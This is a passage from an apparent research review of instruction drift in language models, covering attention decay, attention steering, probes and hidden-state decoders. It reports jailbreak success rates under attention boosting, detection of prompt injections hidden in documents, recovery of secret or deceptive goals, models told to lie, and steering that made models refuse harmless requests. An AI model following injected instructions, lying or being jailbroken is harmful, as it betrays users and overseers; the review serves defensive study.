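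Xiang concludes that the forgetting requires dilution. This is convincing for untrained models, whose attention is close to uniform, but less so for trained ones, because a strong enough boost would preserve the prompt's influence regardless of what had been weakening it.

The boost also improved compliance. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. At a boost strength of 0.5, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, that share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, but the share of outputs that discussed the instruction itself in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler after the story had ended, because the test forced the model to continue to a fixed length.

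A more natural test used eight-turn conversations in which the user kept asking in English for the next chapter. Without a boost, the larger model stayed in French throughout 78% of the conversations. This rose to 84% and 91% with two strengths of the growing boost, and to 84% and 88% with constant boosts of the same average size. Each condition had 32 conversations, so the difference between 91% and 88% is a single conversation. In late turns, the model did not talk about the instruction more than usual.

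If models stopped complying because the prompt's share of attention was steadily shrinking, a boost that grows with the text should work better than a constant one. The growing boost showed no clear advantage in either test. More attention to an instruction evidently helps these small models follow it, but the results do not show that they stop because of the 1/t law.

### The case for a stable level

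Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They used GPT-4.1 as the example of a model that sticks to the goal. At each turn, they gave GPT-4.1 and a test model the same conversation and measured D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' token probabilities. D is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

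In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to use exactly three bullet points, an academic tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − effect of reminders

If g pulls D down when it is high and up when it is low, D will hover around a level D*. To estimate this level, they fitted a straight line to the changes:

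D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t), which gives D* = −a/b

For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was 20.4. With reminders at turns 3 and 6, it fell to 17.6.

b can be negative even if nothing pulls the model back. If D were a fresh random draw around a fixed average at every turn, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1. The fitted values without reminders were close to that, at −1.05 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and −0.96 for GPT-4.1 compared with itself. Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit.

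Some of the estimates contradict the theory. With reminders, the estimate of b for LLaMA-3.1-8B was −2.44. Taken literally, this means D would overshoot D* at each turn and land 44% farther from it on the other side. Reminders also raised the estimated level for LLaMA-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7.

The evidence that reminders help is stronger in a second task, where models played customers of an online shop or an airline. Reminders of the customer's goal reduced average divergence from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12% in three models, and a judge model's ratings rose by 16% to 27%. But this divergence is an indirect measure of drift, because a model can follow every rule in different words from GPT-4.1's, or match it closely when both break a rule.

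A flat curve over eight turns does not rule out a power law either, because a power law also flattens. With α = 0.6, adding 900 tokens shrinks the gap by 75% at t = 100 but by only 5% at t = 10,000. Compliance can also stabilize at a poor level. If Qwen 3.5's compliance with Gamage's bullet-point ban was settling, the level was close to zero.

A better test of the theory is to make a model deviate from an instruction and see whether it starts following it again without a reminder. Menon and colleagues came close to this in their experiments with inherited histories. Only two of their models consistently recovered under pressure, so any restoring force seems to depend heavily on the model.

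### What to expect from a model trained to obey

All of the trained models for which Xiang reports α had learned only to predict text. The prompts were ordinary sentences followed by unrelated Wikipedia passages. Forgetting an irrelevant sentence helps a model predict such a passage, which may be why training sped up the forgetting. But a standing instruction stays relevant, and training that rewards compliance could teach attention heads to keep giving it high logits. The softmax calculation allows this, since a logit advantage of 6.3 would preserve a 10% share of attention even after a million tokens.

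The theorem still applies to a model trained this way if the model meets its conditions, but the theorem sets no useful limit within any existing context window. It does not predict that such a model will lose an instruction after 10,000 tokens, or after a million.

The little direct evidence available suggests that training helps but does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B-chat, which Meta trained with human feedback, gave the system prompt more attention than the original LLaMA2-7B did, but its attention still declined. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026) measured output probabilities and found that the effect of changing the prompt faded over 100 tokens, though in two of three instruction-tuned models it remained larger than the effect of merely rewording the prompt.

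If the equilibrium account is right, compliance should dip and then level off. Training should lower the level at which drift settles and make the model more likely to recover after a violation. If the dilution account is right, the instruction's influence should keep falling, ever more slowly, unless something repeats the instruction or shortens the context.

Neither theory predicts how much influence an instruction needs for the model to follow it. An instruction only has to make the right token more likely than the alternatives, so its influence could fall sixteenfold and still be enough. If the instruction opposes a strong habit, such as writing summaries in bullet points, a much smaller fall could make the model stop following it.

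## Measuring attention to the instruction

To find out how much attention a model has to pay to an instruction to follow it, researchers have recorded attention weights while models obey or break rules. The basic measure is attention share, the sum of the weights that a head gives to the instruction's tokens. For head h in layer l at step t, it is

share(l, h, t) = Σ α(l, h, t, j), added up over every token j in the instruction

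If an instruction has four tokens and a head gives them weights of 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, the instruction's share of that head's attention is 0.08. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 of these shares for every token it generates. Researchers reduce them to one number by choosing a head or averaging over heads, layers or steps. Their choices differ so much that figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

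### A drop between replies

Li and colleagues developed their cone argument to explain measurements from one attention head, the 11th in layer 24 of LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention fell between replies but hardly at all within them. Uniform attention would not produce this pattern. With a 100-token system prompt and 200 tokens in every message, a uniform share would fall from 33% to 20% during the first reply, and then by less, to 14%, during the user's next message.

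The data come from one attention head in a model that was not used in the drift experiments, which tested LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5. The researchers did not compare attention between replies that followed the system prompt and replies that broke it. They acknowledge that they showed only that drift and falling attention occur together.

To test whether more attention would reduce drift, they developed a method called split-softmax. It replaces the system prompt's share π in every head with a larger one:

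new share = π^k, with k between 0 and 1

With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and a share of 25% becomes 50%. The method scales down the weights on all other tokens so the weights still sum to one.

Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on LLaMA2-70B-chat in 16-turn conversations, using 20 pairings of five system prompts. Stronger settings improved compliance but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They therefore compared split-softmax with two other methods at the same loss of MMLU accuracy. One repeated the system prompt before user messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference in its token probabilities. Split-softmax produced equal or better compliance overall.

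This shows that extra attention can strengthen an instruction, but not that the instruction had weakened because it lost attention. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation, when the prompt's share of attention had fallen least, and worse later. That isn't strong evidence against attention decay, because repetition keeps adding new copies of the prompt as the conversation goes on.

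### Attention after reasoning

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, studied a drop in compliance within a single reply. They asked models to reason step by step before answering prompts from IFEval, a set of 541 requests with rules that a program can check. Reasoning lowered compliance in nearly every model. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Some models' reasoning focused on planning the content and missed a simple rule, such as a word limit. Other models added something helpful that broke a rule, such as a comment when the reply had to contain only a quotation.

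To measure attention to the rules, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that stated a constraint. They then calculated the average weight per constraint token, over all heads in a layer and all steps of the final answer. This gives a drop for each prompt:

drop = attention without reasoning − attention with reasoning

Attention to the instruction dropped in most cases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the average drop was larger for prompts where reasoning had lowered compliance than where it had raised compliance. The difference was clearest in the early and middle layers.

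Some drop in attention is inevitable because the added reasoning dilutes it. Longer reasoning in the failed cases could also have made their drop larger, but Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance. Their comparison is better evidence of a link between attention and rule-breaking than the 2024 conversations, because it uses the same prompts in both conditions and separates good outcomes from bad ones.

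They describe low attention as predictive of failure, but their evidence is a difference between group averages in one small model. They don't report how accurately the drop identifies individual failures. Attention fell in most cases, including many where compliance did not, so an alarm that went off at every drop would often be wrong.

### More attention in failed answers

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They took problems that a model had already solved, derived constraints from its correct answers, such as their length, style or method, and had it solve the problems again with these constraints added to the prompt. The constraints should not have lowered the model's accuracy, but even Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 85% of the questions that required combining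 several facts. In one maths problem, it correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

Their attention score corrects for how much of the context the constraints take up. At each step, they find the smallest set of tokens that together hold half of a head's attention. The score is

score = (constraint tokens in the set / all tokens in the set) ÷ (constraint tokens in the context / all tokens in the context)

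Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tokens in the context come from the constraints, as do 6 of the 40 tokens in the set. The score is 15% ÷ 5% = 3, so constraint tokens are three times as common in the set as in the context. Qi and colleagues averaged this score over all heads in the last four layers.

Across seven models solving maths problems, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end. The researchers suggest that too much attention to the constraints interferes with solving the problem. But a model might also attend to its instructions more after its reasoning has gone wrong.

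Part of the rise in the scores comes from the formula. If the context in the example grew to 2,000 tokens and the set stayed the same, the score would double to 6. A difference in length between failed and successful answers could therefore contribute to the gap.

This result is compatible with the one from *When Thinking Fails*, because a failure here was a wrong answer rather than a broken rule. In a related test with required keywords, models satisfied over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had previously solved. A model may break a rule that gets too little of its attention, but too much attention to the rule may distract it from the task, in which case a high share is not always a good sign.

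### Can attention serve as an alarm?

A useful alarm has to go off more often in failures than in successes. Rana (2026) checked this in *Semantic Gravity Wells* with 2,500 prompts that asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a one-word answer but banned the obvious one. For example, one might ask for the capital of France and forbid the word "Paris". The model's most likely answer contained the banned word in 624 cases.

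Attention to the instruction was almost identical in failures and successes. Among prompts where the model strongly favoured the banned word, "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention in both groups. The instruction's mention of the banned word received 1.1% in failures and 1.2% in successes.

Rana also tested two possible warning signs. One was that the model attended more to the banned word than to "Do not". The other was that adding the instruction made the banned word more probable, which is a simple measure of counterfactual influence. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows how often a warning would have been right.

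| Warning sign | Failures with the sign | Successes with the sign | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the banned word than to "Do not" | 89.6% | 92.6% | 24% |
| Instruction raised the banned word's probability | 27.2% | 12.8% | 41% |

Failures made up 25% of all prompts, so the attention sign was no better than choosing prompts at random. The first version of the paper lacked the figures for successes, and without them a sign present in 90% of failures would have looked impressive. The probability sign did better but missed almost three-quarters of the failures. It also had a built-in advantage, because a high probability for the banned word makes that word the model's most likely answer.

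Rana recommends monitoring probabilities instead of attention. However, the prompts were short, and the attention figures were averages over all heads at the first token of the answer. A particular head might still give a useful warning in a long conversation.

The best detection figure comes from *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026). Its Fatigue Index combines three signals at every step: attention to the prompt (40% of the index), the uncertainty of the next-token probabilities (35%) and the distance of the hidden state from its value at the end of the prompt (25%). Across nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the index predicted worse task performance with an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5.

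That figure is for the whole index rather than attention alone, and it concerns output quality, not whether the model broke a particular rule. Marwah and colleagues consider attention insufficient alone because it can drop briefly without any failure. Attention also depends heavily on context length. With a context of 1,446 tokens, attention to the prompt was close to zero from the start, but with 192 tokens it was much higher. An alarm with a fixed threshold could therefore go off for every long prompt.

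Attention also failed to predict success in robots that pick up objects on request. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) measured attention to the words that distinguished one request from the others in the same scene. The correlation between this attention and the success rate was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.21. That interval, based on only 48 observations, is consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one.

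No paper discussed here reports an AUROC for detecting instruction violations from attention share alone. Until one does, a low share is better treated as a reason to check the output than as evidence that the model has stopped following a rule.

### What an attention share leaves out

Attention to the instruction is a poor warning sign partly because attention heads do different jobs. If one of a layer's 32 heads went from placing 40% of its attention on the instruction to placing none, the layer's average would fall by only 1.25 percentage points. That head might be the one that matters for following the instruction, or it might be irrelevant.

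Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, show how hard it is to identify the right heads. They increased attention to the instructions in one head of Llama 3.1 8B at a time. The effect on compliance varied widely between heads, and many of the changes reduced compliance below that of the unmodified model. Changing every head in a single layer was similarly unreliable. Changing all heads in all layers worked best, which suggests that the model's use of the instructions is spread across many heads and layers.

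Another problem is attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first one in the context, that attract a lot of weight without contributing much information. A system prompt usually comes at the start, so a sum over its tokens may include the sink. The share could then stay high even if the head had stopped drawing information from the instruction. A sink can also lower Qi and colleagues' score. If the first token holds 60% of a head's attention and is not part of a constraint, the set that holds half of the attention contains only that token. The score is then zero, however the head divides the other 40%.

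Xiang calls attention weights an unreliable proxy for the flow of information because of attention sinks. The share of attention on the instruction also excludes indirect influence, so an instruction that receives little direct attention may still affect the output through later tokens that carry its information.

A model can also fail to follow an instruction while its heads attend strongly to it. An attention weight measures how strongly a head reads from a token, but not what the rest of the model does with the result. In Gong's memory experiments, the relevant heads usually attended to the right letter even when the model missed the match.

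### Changing attention to test its effect

Experiments that change attention give better evidence of cause than measurements alone. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), for example, blocks attention in models that handle both images and text, using prompts that specify which of the two to rely on. Blocking attention between the content and the words that specified the source substantially reduced compliance, while blocking it between the content and other instructions, such as the required output format, had little effect. The result did not depend on the order of the two kinds of instruction, so position cannot explain it. Attention involving the words that specified the source was therefore necessary for following this instruction, although the experiment did not test drift.

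The other approach, attention steering, increases attention to the instruction while the model writes. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, which adds the same constant to the attention logits of all instruction tokens in every head. This multiplies those tokens' weights by a fixed factor before softmax rescales all the weights to sum to one. SpotLight, Venkateswaran and Contractor's method, acts only when the instruction's share of attention is below a target, and multiplies the instruction tokens' weights by the target divided by the current share. An earlier method, PASTA, reduces the weights on all other text in selected heads.

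The table shows how each method would change two starting shares in a single head, calculated from the formulas.

| Method and setting | A 4% share becomes | A 20% share becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | 20% | 45% |
| InstABoost, M = 5 | 17% | 56% |
| SpotLight, target of 10% | 9% | 20% |
| PASTA, other text multiplied by 0.01 | 81% | 96% |

Guardieiro and colleagues tested InstABoost, which increases the model's attention to the instruction, on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B. Average success rose from 69% to 88% for instructions to express an emotion, and from 86% to 92.5% for instructions to adopt an AI persona. It did not improve for question answering or avoiding toxic text.

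Their largest gain is harder to interpret. On jailbreaking tasks, which try to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, success rose from zero to 59%. But interfering with the model's safety training by adding a random vector to its hidden states achieved 82.5%, so success on these tasks evidently does not require the model to follow the instruction more closely.

SpotLight provides the most relevant test for drift. Venkateswaran and Contractor wrote 300 conversations with five user turns and five instructions each. Across seven models, accuracy fell over the conversation by an average of 18.2% without attention steering and 9.3% with it. In Granite 3.1 8B, steering reduced the drop from 22.1% to 6.3%. These results are good evidence that extra attention to the instructions can prevent part of the decline.

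SpotLight's result is weaker evidence that lost attention caused the decline, because the method also helps when there has been no time for drift. On single-turn prompts, it raised the share in which the model followed every instruction by an average of 26%. Repeating the instructions at every turn also reduced the drop from about 20% to about 5%. Xiang's boosting test had a similar limitation, since a boost that grew with the text worked no better than a constant one. An experiment could isolate the cause by restoring the instruction's share of attention to its first-turn level, and no higher, then checking whether compliance also returned to its first-turn level.

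Steering can also make responses worse. With SpotLight's target set to 40%, a model told to sound sad ignored a question about how to define art and wrote only about its sadness. With higher targets, models also more often refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and with PASTA, two models refused all of them. InstABoost reduced relevance and fluency less, but Guardieiro and colleagues had tuned its strength on separate examples of each task. A developer would have to choose a strength for untested instructions.

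The methods also require access to the model's attention layers, so users of a closed commercial model cannot apply them. SpotLight increased the average response time on IFEval from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.0 to 5.3 seconds for Granite. It also used more memory because it is incompatible with some of the caching that normally speeds up generation.

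## Reading the instruction from hidden states

Attention heads add the information they take from an instruction to the model's hidden states, so researchers have also looked for the instruction there. They have tested whether hidden states contain the instruction, whether hidden states can be used to predict compliance, and whether changing hidden states changes what the model writes. A positive result on the first test doesn't guarantee one on the other two, because a model may store an instruction without using it.

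### How a linear probe works

Most of this research uses linear probes. A linear probe turns one hidden state into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, h = (2, −1), and training had produced w = (1.5, 1) and b = −1. Then w · h + b = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and p is about 0.73. In Llama 3.1 8B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

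To train a probe, researchers run the model on many examples, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and label each example yes or no. They then adjust w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the examples labelled yes and low probabilities to those labelled no. If the labels record whether the prompt banned bullet points, a successful probe shows that the hidden state represents the ban. Labels that record whether the reply avoided bullet points show only that compliance is predictable from the hidden state, which may be for reasons unrelated to the ban, such as whether the user asked for a list.

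The test examples also have to be independent of the training examples. Hidden states from the same response resemble one another, so a probe trained on half of a response may do well on the other half only because of that resemblance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and testing a probe on each group after training it on the other four.

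A probe can also score well by relying on something trivial, such as prompt length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the probe was using more than length, but a score of 0.66 would not have shown that.

Probes for instruction drift need to be compared with a baseline that uses only position, because if violations become more common later in a conversation, a probe could predict them from token position alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a suitable comparison for agents. It trains probes on hidden states taken after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, and compares each probe with a baseline that uses only the token position, its logarithm and the number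 of turns. It also trains probes on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance.

### Is the instruction represented?

*Patches of Nonlinearity* looks for a stored instruction by copying hidden states from one run of a model to another. In the first run, an OLMo-2 model reads an instruction, such as one to state an animal's typical colour, followed by the name of an animal. In the second, a filler token replaces the instruction. The experimenters copy the hidden state at the instruction's last token into the filler's position and check how highly the model then ranks the right answer. Copying this state moved the right answer up the ranking, even though the token it came from was only a full stop or a colon.

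The paper calls these states instruction vectors. The vectors for 200 paraphrases of the same instruction clustered together, apart from those for other instructions, so they reflect more than the exact wording. Copying two layers at once produced a larger gain than the sum of the gains from copying each layer alone. A probe that reads only one layer may therefore miss part of how the instruction works.

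Models without instruction tuning formed similar vectors, but according to the paper, only instruction tuning enabled the vectors to select the right computation in later layers. This is early evidence that a model can represent an instruction without being able to use it.

Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *SAIF* (2025) uses one to find features linked to particular instructions, and concludes that steering a model towards an instruction requires a set of these features.

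For length instructions, *LARFT* (2026) trains one probe on the first token of a response and another on the last. The first can predict the final length, mainly from about layer 10 onwards, and the second can estimate the length so far from as early as layer 2. But the first probe predicts the length the model will write, which may differ from the length the user requested, so it could be accurate even if the model ignored the instruction.

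### Turning hidden states into a list of instructions

A probe tests for one thing chosen in advance, but an agent may have dozens of instructions, including some that its developer never anticipated. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list them all from the hidden states. Given the hidden states of a model writing an email, for example, it might list instructions to be polite, mention the date of a meeting and keep a surprise party secret.

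PRISM takes the hidden-state vectors from layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B at the last 128 tokens of a response. A trained layer converts these 128 vectors into inputs for the same model, which then writes the list with a small set of extra trained weights switched on. While writing the list, the model is given neither the prompt nor the text of the response.

Training used about 280,000 prompts. Qwen3.5-9B first extracted the instructions from each prompt, and in a manual check of 180 extracted items, 176 were correct. In the first stage of training, PRISM learned to reproduce these lists from the hidden states. In the second, it wrote six lists for each example, a judge model scored them, and training made the better ones more likely. The score is

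score = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

Coverage is the share of the true instructions that appear in the list, and hallucination is the share of listed items that are unsupported. The penalty applies to lists more than 1.5 times as long as the true one, or less than half as long. If a prompt contains five instructions and PRISM lists four of them plus one unsupported item, coverage is 80%, hallucination is 20%, and the score is 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.72.

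Gressel and colleagues tested PRISM on 1,000 new prompts. A quarter were ordinary requests and a quarter had many constraints on role, style or format. The rest contained either a secret goal or an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a document. The table compares PRISM with two earlier systems that turn hidden states into text, and with GPT-5.5, which was given only the response.

| System | Score | Coverage | Hallucination |
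|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.754 | 76.7% | 2.0% |
| PRISM after the first stage only | 0.653 | 69.1% | 3.7% |
| Activation Oracles | 0.532 | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| LatentQA | 0.434 | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.5, response only | 0.361 | 59.0% | 0.0% |

Activation Oracles comes closest to PRISM's score, at 0.532, but only PRISM was trained on this score. GPT-5.5, which had no access to hidden states, comes closest on coverage. It made nothing up, so its low score comes entirely from the length penalty. The benefit of reading hidden states is therefore best judged by comparing PRISM's 76.7% coverage with GPT-5.5's 59.0%, though some of that gap may also come from PRISM's practice at writing lists in the expected form.

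Gressel and colleagues also tested where PRISM's information comes from. They kept the response fixed and recomputed its hidden states while preventing the response tokens from attending to the prompt. Coverage fell from 76.7% to 53.8% overall, and from 76.1% to 48.1% for prompts with many constraints. Some instructions can evidently be recovered from the response text, much as a reader could guess an instruction to write in French from a French reply. For the others, PRISM depends on information that the response tokens get from the prompt through attention.

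None of this shows that an instruction is affecting what the model writes. PRISM's output is scored against the instructions in the prompt, whether or not the model followed them. Qwen3.5-9B carried out none of 1,500 disguised harmful requests, yet PRISM recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions. In a test of deceptive goals, the model complied in 9 of 300 cases, and PRISM recovered 87.1%.

PRISM could therefore list a ban on bullet points while the model was writing a bullet point. This would help rule out the possibility that the instruction had been deleted, but so would reading the model's input. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not identify which instructions shaped the response, and they propose labelling instructions as followed, refused or ignored in future work.

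### Does the representation predict compliance?

Probes that predict compliance need labels based on what the model did. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates responses that follow an instruction from those that break it. Their probes had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks when the kinds of instruction were in their training data, but were close to chance on other kinds of instruction.

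A general signal for compliance should have worked in both cases. Heo and colleagues found that the direction was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the task or instruction was. The probes may have learned which wordings of a particular instruction the model tends to follow.

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) also found little evidence of a signal shared across tasks. They trained probes for nine tasks, such as writing a set number of words, avoiding a word or producing a positive review, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. A single probe trained on all nine tasks did worse than probes trained for each task, and most probes transferred poorly to other tasks. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, some of the directions the probes used were more active in ordinary text with no instruction, so those probes had probably picked up general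 features of language.

These results suggest that a developer would need a separate probe for each kind of rule. That may be practical for a few important rules, but not for every instruction a user might give.

Some failures can be predicted before the model writes anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict success at maths and coding. The table shows the maths results for GPT-OSS-20B, which has three levels of reasoning effort. The last two columns are AUROCs.

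| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Question length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The linear probe became less accurate as the model reasoned more. A more complex probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was probably there in a form that a linear probe could not read. The outcome may also have depended more on the reasoning, which had not yet happened when the probe took its reading.

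A similar limit would apply to a standing instruction. A probe at the end of the prompt might identify rules that the model is likely to break from the start, but it cannot account for a violation at turn 10 that the model then copies. Lugoloobi and colleagues also predicted wrong answers rather than broken rules.

### An instruction that is present but not carried out

The closest thing to constraint neglect in this research comes from an experiment on lying. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to answer truthfully or to lie about statements such as "A group of lions is called a pride". The model sometimes answered truthfully when told to lie.

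The researchers computed one direction from the difference between honest answers and successful lies. They did not use failed lies to compute it, but the failed lies still looked like successful lies along this direction. The hidden states therefore reflected the instruction to lie even when the model was not obeying it. The researchers computed a second direction from the difference between successful and failed lies, and the failed lies looked like honest answers along it.

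A probe for the first direction would detect that the instruction was present, and a probe for the second would detect that the model was not carrying it out. The second direction was constructed to separate successful from failed lies, so the fact that it separates them is weak evidence on its own. But Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on these two directions and a third that separates true from false statements. It distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy on new statements, compared with 33% for guessing, and with 77% accuracy on new system prompts. The three cases began to separate around layer 9 of 32, well before the model produced its answer.

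The failures came in answers to single questions, and safety training discourages models from following an instruction to lie but not from following a formatting rule. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can measure the presence of an instruction separately from its effect, which neither PRISM nor a restatement probe does.

### Does changing the hidden state change behaviour?

A probe can predict behaviour from a hidden state that has no influence on it. To test for influence, researchers change the hidden states and see whether the output changes, a method called activation steering. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) computes a steering vector by comparing prompts with and without an instruction:

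v = average hidden state with the instruction − average hidden state without it

While the model writes, software adds the vector v, multiplied by a strength c, to each hidden state at a chosen layer. This made the model better at following instructions about format, length and including particular words. It also worked when the prompt did not contain the instruction, so the vector can partly replace the written instruction.

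Heo and colleagues moved hidden states along their compliance direction. This raised compliance more than random changes of the same kind did, but the gains were small. This fits their probe results, since a direction that mostly reflects the phrasing of the prompt might improve compliance about as much as rewording the instruction would.

Yang and colleagues made a more targeted change, replacing the output of selected attention heads in honest runs with the average output of the same heads in lying runs. Replacing the output of a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the shift towards lying, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Only a few heads may therefore matter for following a particular instruction, which would explain why attention averaged over all heads is a poor warning sign.

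These experiments show that hidden states can carry an instruction's influence, but they don't show that drift occurs because the stored instruction has weakened. A steering vector that works without a written instruction would probably also help if the model still represented the instruction but gave more weight to its own earlier replies. Experiments that increase attention to the instruction have the same limitation.

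### When detection does not bring control

Research on factual errors shows the clearest gap between detection and control. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers to 500 trivia questions in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. They then steered each model along the direction that distinguished right from wrong answers, using six strengths. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

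The probes were only moderately accurate, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. A simpler measure, the average probability the model gave to its own words, did better in five of the seven models. Its largest advantage in the published table was 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, though the abstract gives 0.157. Rana likewise found that token probabilities predicted the use of a banned word better than attention did.

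A probe's main advantage is that it can give a warning before the model writes anything, whereas output confidence is available only afterwards. But even this advantage was uncertain, because the probe was significantly more accurate before the first word than four tokens later in only two of the seven models. Only one of those two results remained significant after correcting for testing seven models.

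Steering may have failed because the direction was only a by-product of the error, or because Roy and colleagues changed one layer at one position. The models may also have lacked the facts needed to answer, which no general direction towards truth can supply. Missing facts are less of a problem for standing instructions, because a model that has just written three replies without bullet points can clearly write a fourth. The result is therefore weak evidence against steering a model back to a rule, but it does show that a developer with a working detector cannot assume that steering in the opposite direction will fix the problem.

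### Has anyone detected the moment an instruction stops working?

None of the studies discussed here has detected the moment when an instruction stops affecting a model's output. The closest study detects a new instruction as it arrives.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document or web page that the model reads. They recorded the model's hidden state after it read the user's request and again after it read the document, then trained linear probes on the difference. The best probes had AUROCs of at least 0.99 in all six models, including on kinds of attack absent from the training data.

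The probes detected more than the presence of a question in an unexpected place. In one test, some documents told the model to answer a question, while others contained the same question as part of the text, for example after the words "you may be wondering". In Phi-3 3.8B, a probe at layer 7 barely distinguished the two (AUROC 0.577), but a probe at layer 23 distinguished them almost perfectly (0.997).

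Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a small network to measure, word by word, how far the hidden state had moved from its value after the original request. Averaged over 2,300 documents, the distance began to rise when the injected instruction started and kept growing as the model read more of it, which is the kind of pattern a drift detector would need.

But the distance was about the same whether or not the model went on to carry out the injected instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe their method as detecting task drift, but they labeled examples by whether a document contained an instruction, not by whether the model abandoned the user's task. In ordinary instruction drift, the context may contain no new instruction to detect, only accumulating text and the model's own replies.

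Rocchetti and Ferrara tested probes at successive points in a response. Accuracy was about 50% before the response began, rose sharply once it started, stayed between 85% and 95%, and peaked at the final token. They conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write and do little planning beforehand.

The design of the experiment does not support that conclusion. During the test, the models read a fixed set of texts instead of writing their own responses. To create failures, the researchers paired a prompt with a response that was correct for a different version of the prompt, so a 20-word sentence might follow a request for five words. A language model reads from left to right, so its hidden states at the end of the prompt could not depend on which response came next. Accuracy at that point had to be close to 50%, even for a model that plans every response in detail. The later accuracy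 shows that the hidden states reflect a mismatch between request and response, which is useful but is not evidence of monitoring.

Each response also had one label for its whole length. A probe trained this way could score 95% at every point even if no response in the data began by following a rule and then broke it. Heo and colleagues' probes were close to chance in the middle of responses that the models had written themselves. That might be because the rule often doesn't apply at a middle token. For example, the hidden state halfway through an essay may contain little information about whether the essay will end with a required phrase.

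PRISM gives a different view of the same period. Gressel and colleagues moved its 128-token window along each response.

| Tokens of the response | Responses long enough | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–128 | 1,000 | 79.4% |
| 129–256 | 881 | 71.0% |
| 257–384 | 717 | 69.1% |
| 513–640 | 370 | 68.6% |
| 897–1,024 | 182 | 66.4% |

The later rows include only the longer responses, which may have had more complicated prompts. That difference cannot explain all of the first drop in coverage. In the first window, PRISM's coverage of the 881 responses long enough to reach the second window was at least 76.6%, even if it recovered every instruction from the 119 shorter ones. Coverage fell very little after the first drop, so information about the prompt remains readable for about 1,000 tokens, even though Xiang found that a prompt's effect on hidden states shrinks steadily with distance.

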